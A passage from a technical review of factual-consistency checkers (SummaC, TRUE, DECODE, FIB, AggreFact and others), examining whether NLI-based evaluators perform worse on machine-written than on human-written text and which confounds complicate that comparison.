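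One of their baselines, which uses no entailment classifier, suggests that the type of error matters. A parser finds the grammatical links in each sentence, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and the score is the share of the summary's links that also occur in the source. This rule ordered 74.8% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than BERT did. Many errors in this set therefore seem to be broken grammatical links between words that the summariser copied, and BERT trained on MultiNLI was not especially good at detecting them.

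Some of the pairs that were still misordered after training on ANLI are classifier errors, and others are probably labeling errors. In one pair, the source has a man known as Saleh talking about a militant who appears in beheading videos, but the false summary says Saleh appears in them. RoBERTa scored the false summary much higher. In another pair, the "correct" and "incorrect" summaries both report that Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance won departmental elections and differ only in the word "the", so it is hard to see why one was labeled incorrect.

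Studies found different correlations between entailment scores and human ratings. Maynez and colleagues found a moderate correlation on BBC summaries. *FEQA* (2020), which proposed a checker that generates and answers questions, found no significant correlation in most cases on summaries of BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles. The paper again attributed this to word overlap.

### Splitting long documents

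The sentence-pair test gives the classifier one source sentence at a time. The RoBERTa classifier that Mishra and colleagues trained on MultiNLI ordered 81.8% of the sentence pairs correctly, but when it ranked whole summaries against whole articles, the summary it ranked first was correct only 49.5% of the time. For RoBERTa without any NLI training, the figure was 50.5%. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced the FactCC checker, had earlier reported results close to chance with whole articles too.

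Laban and colleagues argued that length was the main cause of these failures. NLI datasets mostly consist of sentence pairs, and in pilot experiments the classifiers failed on documents of fifty sentences or more. In one example, a classifier that read a short document and its summary whole gave the summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the last of its three sentences had no support. The researchers' method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and has the classifier score every combination. With four source sentences (D₁ to D₄) and three summary sentences (S₁ to S₃), this gives a matrix of entailment probabilities:

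| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D₂ | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D₃ | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| D₄ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SummaC has two ways of turning the matrix into a single score. The zero-shot version, which needs no training beyond that of the NLI classifier, takes the highest number in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them to get 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985.

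The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the numbers in each column, because a single high score may be a fluke. It counts how many fall into each of several equal ranges. With five ranges, the S₁ column becomes (2, 0, 1, 0, 1), since two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6 and one is above 0.8. The S₃ column becomes (4, 0, 0, 0, 0). A small convolutional layer then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per summary sentence. The summary's score is the average of these. In practice there are 50 ranges, and the researchers fitted the 50 weights on 10,000 examples from FactCC's artificial training data, leaving the NLI classifier unchanged.

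To test the method, Laban and colleagues converted six existing datasets of labelled news summaries to a common format. CoGenSumm is the data from Falke and colleagues, and XSumFaith holds the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues. The other four are Polytope, SummEval, FRANK and the test data from the FactCC paper. The table gives balanced accuracy. Its whole-document scores come from a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI.

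| Dataset | Whole document | SummaC zero-shot | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 57.6% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| XSumFaith | 57.5% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
| Polytope | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| FactCC | 61.3% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| SummEval | 66.6% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| FRANK | 63.6% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Average | 61.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

The averages suggest that splitting the texts adds about eleven points, but the zero-shot version gained only one point on XSumFaith and Polytope. The small gain on XSumFaith may be because its BBC summaries condense a whole article into one sentence, so often no single source sentence can entail them.

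The comparison also changes the training data along with the method. The whole-document classifier was trained only on MultiNLI, whereas the SummaC versions in the table used a classifier trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC. For VitaminC, people looked at Wikipedia sentences before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. The two versions often share most of their words, so word overlap is of little use in telling them apart.

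Laban and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. With a classifier trained on MultiNLI alone, balanced accuracy was 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% with the zero-shot method on sentence pairs, a gain of 14 points from splitting. With VitaminC added to the training data, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting. Better human-written training data therefore raised whole-text accuracy by almost 16 points. Length was clearly a problem for the MultiNLI classifier, but not an unavoidable one for classifiers trained on short, human-written pairs.

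Using smaller pieces of text did not always give better results. Pairing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences worked slightly better than pairing it with one. Comparing single source sentences with the whole summary worked badly (58.7% with the MultiNLI classifier), because one sentence of an article rarely supports everything in a summary.

Premise length cannot explain the 2019 results of Falke and colleagues, because they had already split the texts into sentences. Their reranking formula takes the maximum over source sentences and the mean over summary sentences, the same as SummaC's zero-shot formula, and four of their five classifiers still did badly. The classifiers themselves were a large part of the problem. When Laban and colleagues used the decomposable attention model in SummaC, its balanced accuracy was 56.9%. BERT, trained on the same photo captions and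 used in the same way, reached 66.6%.

### Training on longer premises

Mishra and colleagues also blamed length, but they changed the training data to address it. The news articles in Falke and colleagues' data average 738 words, more than thirty times the length of a MultiNLI premise. No large NLI dataset had long premises, so Mishra and colleagues converted multiple-choice reading tests into NLI data. The passage becomes the premise, and each answer option, merged with its question into a statement, becomes a hypothesis. Only the hypothesis made from the right answer counts as entailed.

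They converted four reading datasets and trained a RoBERTa classifier on each. The table shows how these classifiers did on the 373 sentence pairs, on single summary sentences from the FactCC data (in balanced accuracy), and in ranking whole summaries. In the last two tests, the premise was the whole article.

| Trained on | Average premise | Sentence pairs | FactCC data, whole article | Summary ranking, whole article |
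|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 81.8% | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 76.4% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 78.3% | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 72.2% | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% | 86.6% | 75.7% |

MultiRC provides the clearest evidence that premise length matters. The classifier trained on it was almost ten points worse than the MultiNLI classifier on sentence pairs, but thirty points better on the FactCC data with whole articles. A general difference in the quality of the training data would not easily explain this reversal. RACE is more ambiguous. Its classifier was also the best on sentence pairs, where training on long premises should not help, so something else about RACE must have helped as well.

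One possible explanation is that the RACE training data contained machine-written text. The researchers used BART, a language model, to turn questions and answers into statements, and fell back on grammatical rules or simple concatenation when BART's output was much longer or shorter than the original question and answer. BART wrote about 89% of the hypotheses in the RACE training set, so the classifier trained on it had learned from model-written hypotheses before it judged model-written summaries. The MultiNLI classifier had not.

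*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work, reports a check on whether the conversion had given the RACE classifier an unfair advantage on other reading tests. The researchers rewrote 200 test items by hand, and the classifier did at least as well on the handwritten versions (55% against 52% on MultiRC, and 72% against 50% on CosmosQA). They concluded that the conversion was not responsible for the results. The check shows that the classifier did not need machine-written hypotheses at test time, but not whether training on them helped with summaries. The researchers had also chosen the items so that the classifier got only about half of the automatic versions right, which made some improvement likely whatever the wording.

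The CosmosQA results are better evidence on this point. BART also wrote more than four fifths of the CosmosQA hypotheses, but the classifier trained on them ranked whole summaries no better than the MultiNLI classifier and did worse on sentence pairs. Training on machine-written hypotheses was therefore not enough by itself to improve on MultiNLI. Machine-written text could still have a smaller benefit, because CosmosQA differs from RACE in size and content as well as premise length.

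Splitting articles was again an effective alternative for the MultiNLI classifier, raising its score from 51.9% to 69.9% on the FactCC data and from 49.5% to 66.4% in the ranking test. With ANLI, whose premises average 54 words, splitting improved the ranking of summaries by 12 points but reduced accuracy on the FactCC data by 5 points. The published paper identifies short premises as the main obstacle to using NLI classifiers for such tasks. That fits the MultiNLI results, but the ANLI results suggest that the best premise length depends on both the training data and the test.

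### A larger classifier on eleven datasets

By 2022, using a larger model could largely make up for not splitting the source. *TRUE* tested a classifier that read each source whole. It was built on T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and trained on ANLI. Across nine datasets, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 81.5 (on a scale where 50 is chance), compared with 81.4 for the zero-shot version of SummaC. The averages exclude VitaminC and another dataset, FEVER, because SummaC's classifier had seen examples from both in training. A smaller T5 model trained on ANLI averaged 76.8.

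The scores on individual datasets could easily be mistaken for evidence about authorship:

| Text being checked | Datasets | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, nearly all written by models | FRANK, SummEval, MNBM and two from QAGS | 77.9 to 89.4 |
| Dialogue | BEGIN, Q², DialFact | 72.7 to 82.6 |
| Paraphrases made by word swaps and machine translation | PAWS | 86.4 |
| Claims written by people | FEVER, VitaminC | 93.2 and 88.3 |

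The classifier averages 82.7 on the five sets of news summaries and 90.8 on the two sets of human-written claims, but genre and the difficulty of the errors could explain the gap at least as well as whether a person or a model wrote the text. The claims are about Wikipedia text, and most of ANLI also comes from Wikipedia, so the classifier was trained on similar text. The PAWS sentences also derive from Wikipedia, and the classifier did almost as well on them as on VitaminC, even though machines had altered them. It scored higher on the model-written summaries in FRANK than on the human-written claims in VitaminC.

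*TRUE* also sorted the examples from ten of the datasets by source length. ROC-AUC fell for sources of more than 200 tokens, even with SummaC, which splits sources up. The drop was modest for the T5 classifier, which still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens. But author and genre probably changed along with length. The long sources are mostly news articles with model-written summaries, while over 40% of all the examples come from FEVER, which uses human-written claims about Wikipedia.

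On BEGIN, a simple count of the words that a dialogue response shares with its source scored 86.4, higher than the T5 classifier's 82.6. Supported responses share far more words with the source than unsupported ones do. On BBC summaries, the same count scored 46.2, slightly worse than chance. A classifier biased towards overlap could therefore do well on one kind of model-written text and badly on another.

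Some of the remaining errors came from mistaken human labels. The researchers looked at 80 examples that all three of the best methods got wrong, and judged the human label to be mistaken in 35 of them. They found 10 mistaken labels in a random sample of 100. Other errors came from differences between the tasks. If a chatbot says it has never heard of stamps, *TRUE* does not count the remark as an inconsistency because it makes no factual claim about the source, but an NLI classifier may well call the response unsupported. This is concept shift, and the same error would occur if a person had made the remark.

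### What these tests can separate

Prevalence is the only one of the five differences between NLI data and model output that these tests can rule out as the cause of the poor results. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC do not depend on prevalence, and every pair in the sentence-pair test contains one correct and one incorrect sentence.

Some direct evidence suggests that the genre of the training data affects accuracy. With networks of the same size, the zero-shot version of SummaC reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6% after training on SNLI's photo captions and 70.9% after training on MultiNLI. With the learned aggregator, the gap was over ten points (62.4% and 73.0%). Laban and colleagues attributed it to the difference between captions and news. Machine authorship cannot explain the gap, because people wrote both training sets and the summaries were the same. However, the two datasets also differ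 in sentence length and in the mistakes they contain, so genre may not be the only cause.

The effect of error type is harder to isolate. VitaminC and ANLI both contain false sentences that are difficult to recognise from surface features, and training on either one improved the detection of errors in summaries. That fits the idea that earlier training data had too few convincing mistakes. However, both datasets also added new genres, and ANLI added longer premises. None of the studies added these properties one at a time.

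These tests hardly ever included both human-written and machine-generated summaries. XSumFaith and MNBM, which both use data from Maynez and colleagues, are exceptions, because journalists wrote a fifth of their summaries. However, *SummaC* and *TRUE* each report one score for the whole set. Even separate scores for human and machine summaries would be difficult to interpret, because the journalists made fewer intrinsic errors than the models did.

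A poor result in one of these tests shows that a particular classifier, used in a particular way, is unreliable on a particular kind of summary, which is useful to know when choosing a checker. But to attribute part of that unreliability to machine authorship, a study would also need to run the same classifier on human-written summaries that cover the same articles and contain similar errors.

The sentence-pair results suggest that classifiers trained on human-written pairs can perform only slightly worse on machine-written text. On short news sentences from a 2018 summariser, the best ones came within two points of crowdworkers. But that test checks only the order of the scores, so it would not detect a general rise or fall in scores that made a checker with a fixed threshold fail.

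## Comparisons that hold the task fixed and change who wrote the text

Several experiments give people and models the same task, which comes closer to isolating the effect of machine authorship, but in each one something besides the writer changes.

### Deliberate and accidental contradictions

People and chatbots both contradict themselves in conversation, so detecting contradictions is a convenient task for comparing text from the two. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE, a dataset for this task. Crowdworkers extended part of an existing conversation between two people by one or two messages, the last of which contradicted something its speaker had said earlier. In one example, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting and later says it sounds delicious.

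The human-written test set has 4,216 dialogues. Half end in a contradiction that three other workers confirmed, and the rest are ordinary conversations from the same sources. For the machine-written test set, workers chatted with a range of bots and marked messages in which the bot contradicted itself. Some workers had instructions to provoke contradictions. Half of this set's 764 dialogues contain a contradiction. In one, the bot describes itself as a stay-at-home mother, then says in its next answer that it has no children yet.

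The researchers compared two kinds of detector, both built on the RoBERTa encoder. The joined detector reads all the earlier messages as one long premise and the last message as the hypothesis. The paired detector compares the last message uₙ with each earlier message uᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest probability of contradiction:

score = max over i of P(contradiction | uᵢ, uₙ)

Both detectors only separate contradictions from everything else, so they pass neutral messages. A consistency checker would have to reject those messages, so these results cover only part of what it must do.

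| Training data | Joined, human-written | Joined, human-bot | Paired, human-written | Paired, human-bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | – | – | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| ANLI (third round) | 82.2% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| Dialogue NLI | 57.2% | 60.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| All of these except DECODE | 84.4% | 61.9% | 86.7% | 77.4% |
| All of these | 97.5% | 77.1% | 94.2% | 83.6% |

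After training on DECODE, the joined detector was 27 points less accurate on bot dialogues than on human ones, and the paired detector was 8.5 points less accurate. These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the human-written test dialogues came from the same collection effort as the training data. Detectors trained on NLI data allow a fairer comparison because they had seen neither kind of dialogue. The paired versions were 4 points less accurate on bot dialogues after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, 11 points after ANLI, and 1 point after Dialogue NLI, a dataset built partly automatically from chats about personal facts. With 764 bot dialogues, the sampling error is about three points in either direction, so the 1-point gap could easily be chance.

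The training data mattered more. Training the paired detector on DECODE instead of SNLI and MultiNLI raised its accuracy on the bots' text by more than 11 points, even though people wrote all three datasets.

A further test helps to explain why pairing transferred better. Nie and colleagues took the contradictory human-written dialogues and deleted the messages that the last one contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The paired detector correctly reported no contradiction in 78.4% of cases, compared with only 34.4% for the joined detector. Nie and colleagues concluded that the joined detector had learned superficial patterns in the training data.

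One of these patterns might come from how the dataset was built. Crowdworkers wrote every contradictory ending on request, while the other endings came from existing conversations, so a detector could learn to tell requested endings from natural ones without comparing any messages. That cue is absent from the human-bot dialogues, where a bot wrote both kinds of ending. Pairing makes such shortcuts less useful because the detector has to find a particular earlier message that contradicts the last one. However, a paired detector cannot follow a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker said.

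Nie and colleagues also ran their best detector on all the messages in the raw human-bot conversations, where only about 4% were contradictions. It found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of its flags were correct. That share was low mostly because contradictions were rare. The same detector had been right about 85% of the time on the balanced set, which came from the same bots.

The main remaining confound is the type of error. A crowdworker asked to write a contradiction will usually pick a clear statement and reverse it. The bot's contradiction about the children is less direct, since detecting it requires the inference that a stay-at-home mother has children. Some of the drop on bot text may come from such differences, in which case it would also appear on contradictions that people make by accident.

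### Training on the bots' own contradictions

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, varied who wrote the training data. They had eight dialogue models, including ChatGPT, answer follow-up questions in existing conversations, and three workers labelled each answer. They then trained one RoBERTa contradiction detector on human-written messages from DECODE and another on the same number of model-written answers. The second detector's training data excluded answers from the model it was tested on.

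| Test set | Trained on human-written text | Trained on model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE, human-written | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| New answers from the eight models | 54.0% to 65.5% | 69.0% to 80.0% |
| Answers in two other conversation collections | 52% to 68% | 64% to 82% |
| DECODE, human-bot | 74.9% | 78.7% |

Each detector did best on the kind of text it was trained on, and the one trained on human-written text was barely better than chance on some models' answers. This is weaker evidence that authorship matters than it looks, because of how the researchers selected the answers. For each question, they sampled 100 candidate answers from a model and kept the one to which Nie and colleagues' detector gave the highest probability of contradiction. The consistent answers in the test set are therefore ones that this detector, which was trained on DECODE, tends to flag by mistake. Another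 detector trained on DECODE would probably make many of the same mistakes, whoever had written the answers.

The human-bot dialogues from DECODE did not go through this selection, and the model-trained detector led by only 4 points on them. When Sato and colleagues trained on all of DECODE, which roughly doubled the human-written data, the human-trained detector reached 82.9% and overtook the model-trained one. They suggest the matching domain helped, since both DECODE and the human-bot set contain conversations between people who have just met.

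A detector trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 77.7% on the human-written dialogues, 72.9% on the human-bot dialogues and an average of 63% on the new answers. The first two figures are close to what Nie and colleagues found. Models wrote both the human-bot contradictions and the new answers, so a change from human to machine authorship cannot explain the ten-point difference between those two sets.

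People also found the new answers harder to judge. When at least one worker saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4% of cases for the human-written messages in DECODE, but in only 30.4% for the model-written answers. In one exchange, a speaker has just had a promising interview, and the model next answers that it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". These statements contradict each other only if they refer to the same interview. The selection probably favoured such borderline cases.

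Some of the models' errors seem characteristic of machines. For seven of the eight models, at least 8% of a sample of contradictory answers also contradicted themselves. One such answer mentions a place that the speaker has visited before in a country they have never been to. Sato and colleagues found no such case among 200 human-written contradictions, but they also found none among 50 from ChatGPT, so this error may have been specific to weaker models.

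### When models write hypotheses to order

In the dialogue studies, people contradicted themselves on purpose, while models did so by accident. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, removed this difference by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions that the SNLI crowdworkers had received. For each photo caption, a model wrote one hypothesis per label. The study used a third of the captions in the SNLI training set and all of those in its evaluation set. The models' hypotheses averaged a little over 9 tokens, close to the human average of 8.1.

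The researchers then ran the hypothesis-only test by training BERT classifiers on the hypotheses without the captions. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), lists the results:

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI crowdworkers | Tested on GPT-4 | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral |
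|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI crowdworkers | 72% | 88% | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 96% | 73% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 81% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral | 51% | 72% | 77% | 86% |

The classifier trained on human-written hypotheses was 16 points more accurate on GPT-4's text than on text by other crowdworkers. It was 2 points less accurate on Llama 2's text and 7 points less accurate on Mistral's. The result for Mistral may partly reflect wrong labels. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 83.7% of Mistral's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI and 94.3% for GPT-4.

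To see where the cues came from, the researchers looked for give-away words. For each word, they calculated how often it occurs with a particular label:

P(label | word) = occurrences of the word with that label ÷ all occurrences of the word

A word counted as a give-away if it appeared with the same label at least 80% of the time. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "outdoors" occurs 8,182 times and appears with the label entailment 97% of the time. "Friends" appears with neutral 94% of the time, and "swimming", which occurs 16,281 times, appears with contradiction 92% of the time. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the true hypothesis and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the false one. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set of GPT-4 hypotheses.

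The SNLI crowdworkers used similar strategies, but GPT-4 applied them with less variety. This probably explains why a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' cues did even better on GPT-4's text. A word-counting classifier with only ten words as features exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

The experimental set-up probably encouraged this repetition. The crowdworkers were advised not to reuse a sentence, but the models processed each caption separately, without access to their earlier outputs. Each model dataset also came from a single model, whereas many crowdworkers contributed to the human one. Some of the words that give away the label came from the instructions. For example, "someone" and "catch", which indicate neutral in Llama 2's hypotheses, both appear in its prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

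These classifiers never received the captions, so they could not check whether a caption supported a hypothesis. Proebsting and Poliak did not test classifiers that receive both texts, and they caution that it is unclear how much the cues would harm such classifiers. The 88% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses therefore doesn't show that an ordinary entailment classifier would be better at checking GPT-4's summaries.

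A model's ordinary mistakes also differ from false sentences that people were asked to write. A faulty news summary is more likely to contain a wrong date than an invented swimming pool, so its errors would include few of the words that give away a deliberately false sentence.

This difference may explain why cues from deliberately false text helped with GPT-4's hypotheses but seem to have misled the joined detector on chatbot text. Like the SNLI crowdworkers, GPT-4 wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label, while the chatbots were given no label to fit.

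### Rewriting a summary without changing what it says

Another way to hold the content fixed is to take an existing summary and have a model reword it. Ramprasad and Wallace started with model-written summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent, each paired with a version in which a person had corrected the error with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good evaluator should raise its score after a correction and keep it about the same after a rewrite.

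Of the six evaluators they tested, only the prompted judge consistently behaved like this. This was GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to rate the summary's consistency with its source. The others failed in different ways:

- SummaC-Conv, the NLI-based checker, showed no increase after corrections but reacted to harmless rewrites.
- QuestEval, which generates and answers questions about the text, showed no meaningful improvement after corrections either.
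- UniEval and AlignScore, two models trained specifically for evaluation, responded to corrections but were too sensitive to rewrites.
- MiniCheck, a fact-checking model trained on synthetic data, also responded to corrections. Its scores often fell when GPT-4 introduced a negation that kept the meaning, as did UniEval's.

One sentence said that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and a rewrite with a negation said that the author did not realise it was not on that day. The facts are the same, but the rewrite is harder to follow, and a person could have written it just as easily. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that most of these evaluators can give inflated scores to summaries that are no more accurate than before.

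The experiment does not isolate the effect of authorship, because the original summaries were already machine-written. The rewrites replaced one model's wording with another's, and the corrections replaced a few of a model's words with a person's. A large change in score after a rewrite shows that the evaluator is sensitive to wording, regardless of who chose it. The researchers checked only some of the rewrites by hand, so a few may contain new errors that a good evaluator should penalise.

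In a separate experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace tested how much the evaluators depend on surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from features such as word overlap, shared names and the ratio of source length to summary length. They classed a summary as easy if the network was confident and correct, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium if it was uncertain. All six evaluators had their highest ROC-AUC on easy summaries. Scores for SummaC-Conv and QuestEval dropped sharply on medium and hard summaries, while those for UniEval, MiniCheck and the prompted judge dropped less on medium ones. All six evaluators performed poorly on hard summaries.

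Some of that decline would occur even with a good evaluator. By definition, the hard group contains the summaries whose human label conflicts with the surface features, and a mistaken label can cause such a conflict. *TRUE* found many mistaken labels among the examples that its three best methods all got wrong. The drop from easy to medium is better evidence that SummaC-Conv relies on surface features, because the network was only uncertain about most of the medium cases.

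The prompted judge has a different weakness. It may use its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace paired factual claims from Wikipedia with false versions of the same claims, and altered the articles to support the false versions. The judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered articles, where the unsupported claim was true. The rate is still low, but the increase matters for sources that contain fiction, misinformation or recent changes, because a consistent summary of a false article has to repeat its false claims.

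### Machine rewrites of expert summaries

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied the rewriting method to long documents. One of its three datasets, SQuALITY, contains science fiction stories with summaries written by experts. GPT-4o rewrote these summaries, making the text machine-written while its content was meant to stay the same. This comes closer to isolating authorship than rewriting a summary that was already machine-written.

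The changes in the evaluators' scores depended on how GPT-4o rewrote the text and on the subject, whereas a reaction to machine authorship as such should have shifted the scores in a similar way for all rewrites. MiniCheck's scores barely moved except after negations, which also caused problems for UniEval on all three datasets. The two SummaC versions reacted moderately to negations and to shortened summaries. AlignScore was fairly stable on the stories, but its scores fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, shortened them or added negations.

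The stability on the stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores were already low. Even with the most surrounding context that the researchers tried, the expert summaries averaged between 0.14 and 0.24 on SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The legal summaries averaged between 0.34 and 0.64 on the same evaluators, so their scores had more room to fall. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would probably reject most of the expert summaries, so a low entailment score on a long, condensed text is not a sign that a machine wrote it.

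Mujahid and colleagues had no human annotators check the rewrites. They used an NLI model to compare each rewrite with the original, which is somewhat circular in a study that tests NLI-based evaluators. Their design also lacks a human control, such as a second expert's paraphrases of the same summaries. Those paraphrases might have changed the scores as much as GPT-4o's did, and only a difference between the two would be evidence of an authorship effect.

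### When authorship gives away the label

Authorship can also distort a test when it is linked to the correct answer. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark called FIB, which pairs a consistent and an inconsistent summary of the same article. The consistent summaries are the human-written ones that came with the articles, corrected where necessary, and the inconsistent ones come from 22 summarisation systems. Without checking the article, a scorer could therefore get every pair right if it always preferred human writing, or every pair wrong if it always preferred machine writing.

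FIB tests language models through the probabilities they assign to text, and no entailment classifier is involved. For a summary s of T tokens and a document d, the main score is

score = (1/T) × [log P(s | d) − log P(s)]

The second term removes the part of the probability that does not depend on the article. Tam and colleagues also tried the first term alone, which measures how probable the summary is given the article.

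To test whether authorship had an effect, they replaced the inconsistent machine-written summaries with consistent ones. Both summaries in a pair were then correct, so a scorer with no preference for either author's style should choose the human one about half the time. In another comparison, they paired each corrected human summary with its uncorrected original, so that people had written both. The table shows how often BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, preferred the corrected human summary on BBC articles.

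| Compared with | Main score | First term alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent machine summary | 72.4% | 32.1% |
| Consistent machine summary | 46.2% | 24.3% |
| Inconsistent human original | 84.9% | 26.5% |

With the main score, BLOOM had little preference between human and machine summaries when both were consistent, so authorship explains little of its 72.4%. The first term alone favoured the machine summary about three times in four, even when both were correct. Much of the 32.1% result therefore reflects a preference for machine wording rather than for false statements. This preference is expected, because summarisation systems choose words to which a language model assigns high probability.

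On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the systems had copied their summaries from the source. With the main score, BLOOM ranked the human summary higher in only about one pair in ten, whether or not the copied summary was consistent. The machine summaries ranked higher because they were copied, so a person who pasted the same sentences together would presumably have produced the same result.

The benchmark's human-written summaries are also less natural than they appear. The researchers had to edit about 90% of the BBC summaries to make them consistent with the articles, usually by removing details that the articles did not mention. One original describes a five-year-old girl found with her dead father in a crashed car that had been in a ditch for some time. The edited version says only that a girl has been found in a crashed car. Such a short, vague sentence is easier for an article to support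 than most summaries by people or models, so differences in detail could also affect the comparison.

An entailment-based evaluator would have the same problem if the supported and unsupported texts in its training or test data had different authors. To avoid this, the data would need both human-written and machine-generated texts under each label, with similar length and detail. Balancing the number of texts per label would not help. The BBC part of FIB contains all four combinations of author and label, but Tam and colleagues did not run entailment classifiers on them.

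### Where the designs agree and clash

Results differ across designs on whether machine text is harder. Paired detectors trained on NLI data scored between 1 and 11 points lower on text from bots than on text from people. A classifier that saw only hypotheses gained 16 points on GPT-4's text, and BLOOM's main score was nearly neutral between human and machine summaries of BBC articles. The studies measured different things, so their results do not cancel out, but they are hard to reconcile with a general penalty for machine authorship.

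The comparisons agree more closely on how much machine-written texts differ from one another. The SNLI-trained hypothesis-only classifier was 23 points more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on Mistral's, a larger gap than it showed between the crowdworkers' hypotheses and any model's. The detector trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 5 points lower on the human-bot dialogues than on the human-written ones, and another 10 points lower on Sato and colleagues' selected answers. An average over all machine text can therefore hide differences larger than the one between human and machine text.

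## Evaluator accuracy sorted by the model that wrote the text

An evaluator that does well on one language model's text may do badly on another's. A few benchmarks can be used to check this because they record which systems wrote the texts or include text from systems of different periods.

### Old and new summarisers in AggreFact

The first large comparison, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), is now mainly of historical interest. It merged nine sets of labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries into three groups. The first group comes mostly from neural networks that predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second comes from early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the third from BART, T5 and PEGASUS, the leading summarisers of the time.

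The benchmark separates summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from those in XSum, which consists of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The table shows balanced accuracy on both. QAFactEval, like QuestEval, generates and answers questions about the text. The last row, from a 2023 revision of the study, is for ChatGPT prompted to answer yes or no.

| Evaluator | CNN/Daily Mail: old | Early | Leading | XSum: old | Early | Leading |
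|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC zero-shot | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 51.4% | 56.1% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | – | – | 73.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 69.2% | 62.6% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the five trained evaluators were on average ten points less accurate on text from the leading systems than on text from the old ones. QAFactEval, the most accurate on the old systems, lost almost 19 points. On XSum, no evaluator in the table lost more than half a point, and QAFactEval gained five.

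Machines wrote the summaries in all three groups, so a change from human to machine writing cannot explain the drop on CNN/Daily Mail. Training on NLI pairs cannot be the only cause, because accuracy also fell for QAFactEval and ChatGPT, neither of which is an entailment classifier.

### Why accuracy fell on only one news source

Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to subtler errors. The newer systems made fewer obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, than the old ones did. The balance between broad types of error changed much less. Extrinsic errors, which add material that the source lacks, made up about half of the errors on CNN/Daily Mail, and only slightly less for newer systems.

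Evaluators miss intrinsic errors, which misreport what the source contains, more often than extrinsic ones. QAFactEval caught 79% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries with an extrinsic error in a noun phrase and 56% of those with an intrinsic one. But if a tenth of all errors changed from extrinsic to intrinsic, its detection rate would fall by only about two points, and its balanced accuracy by about one. Most of the 19-point drop must have come from something else, and errors of the same type may have become harder to spot.

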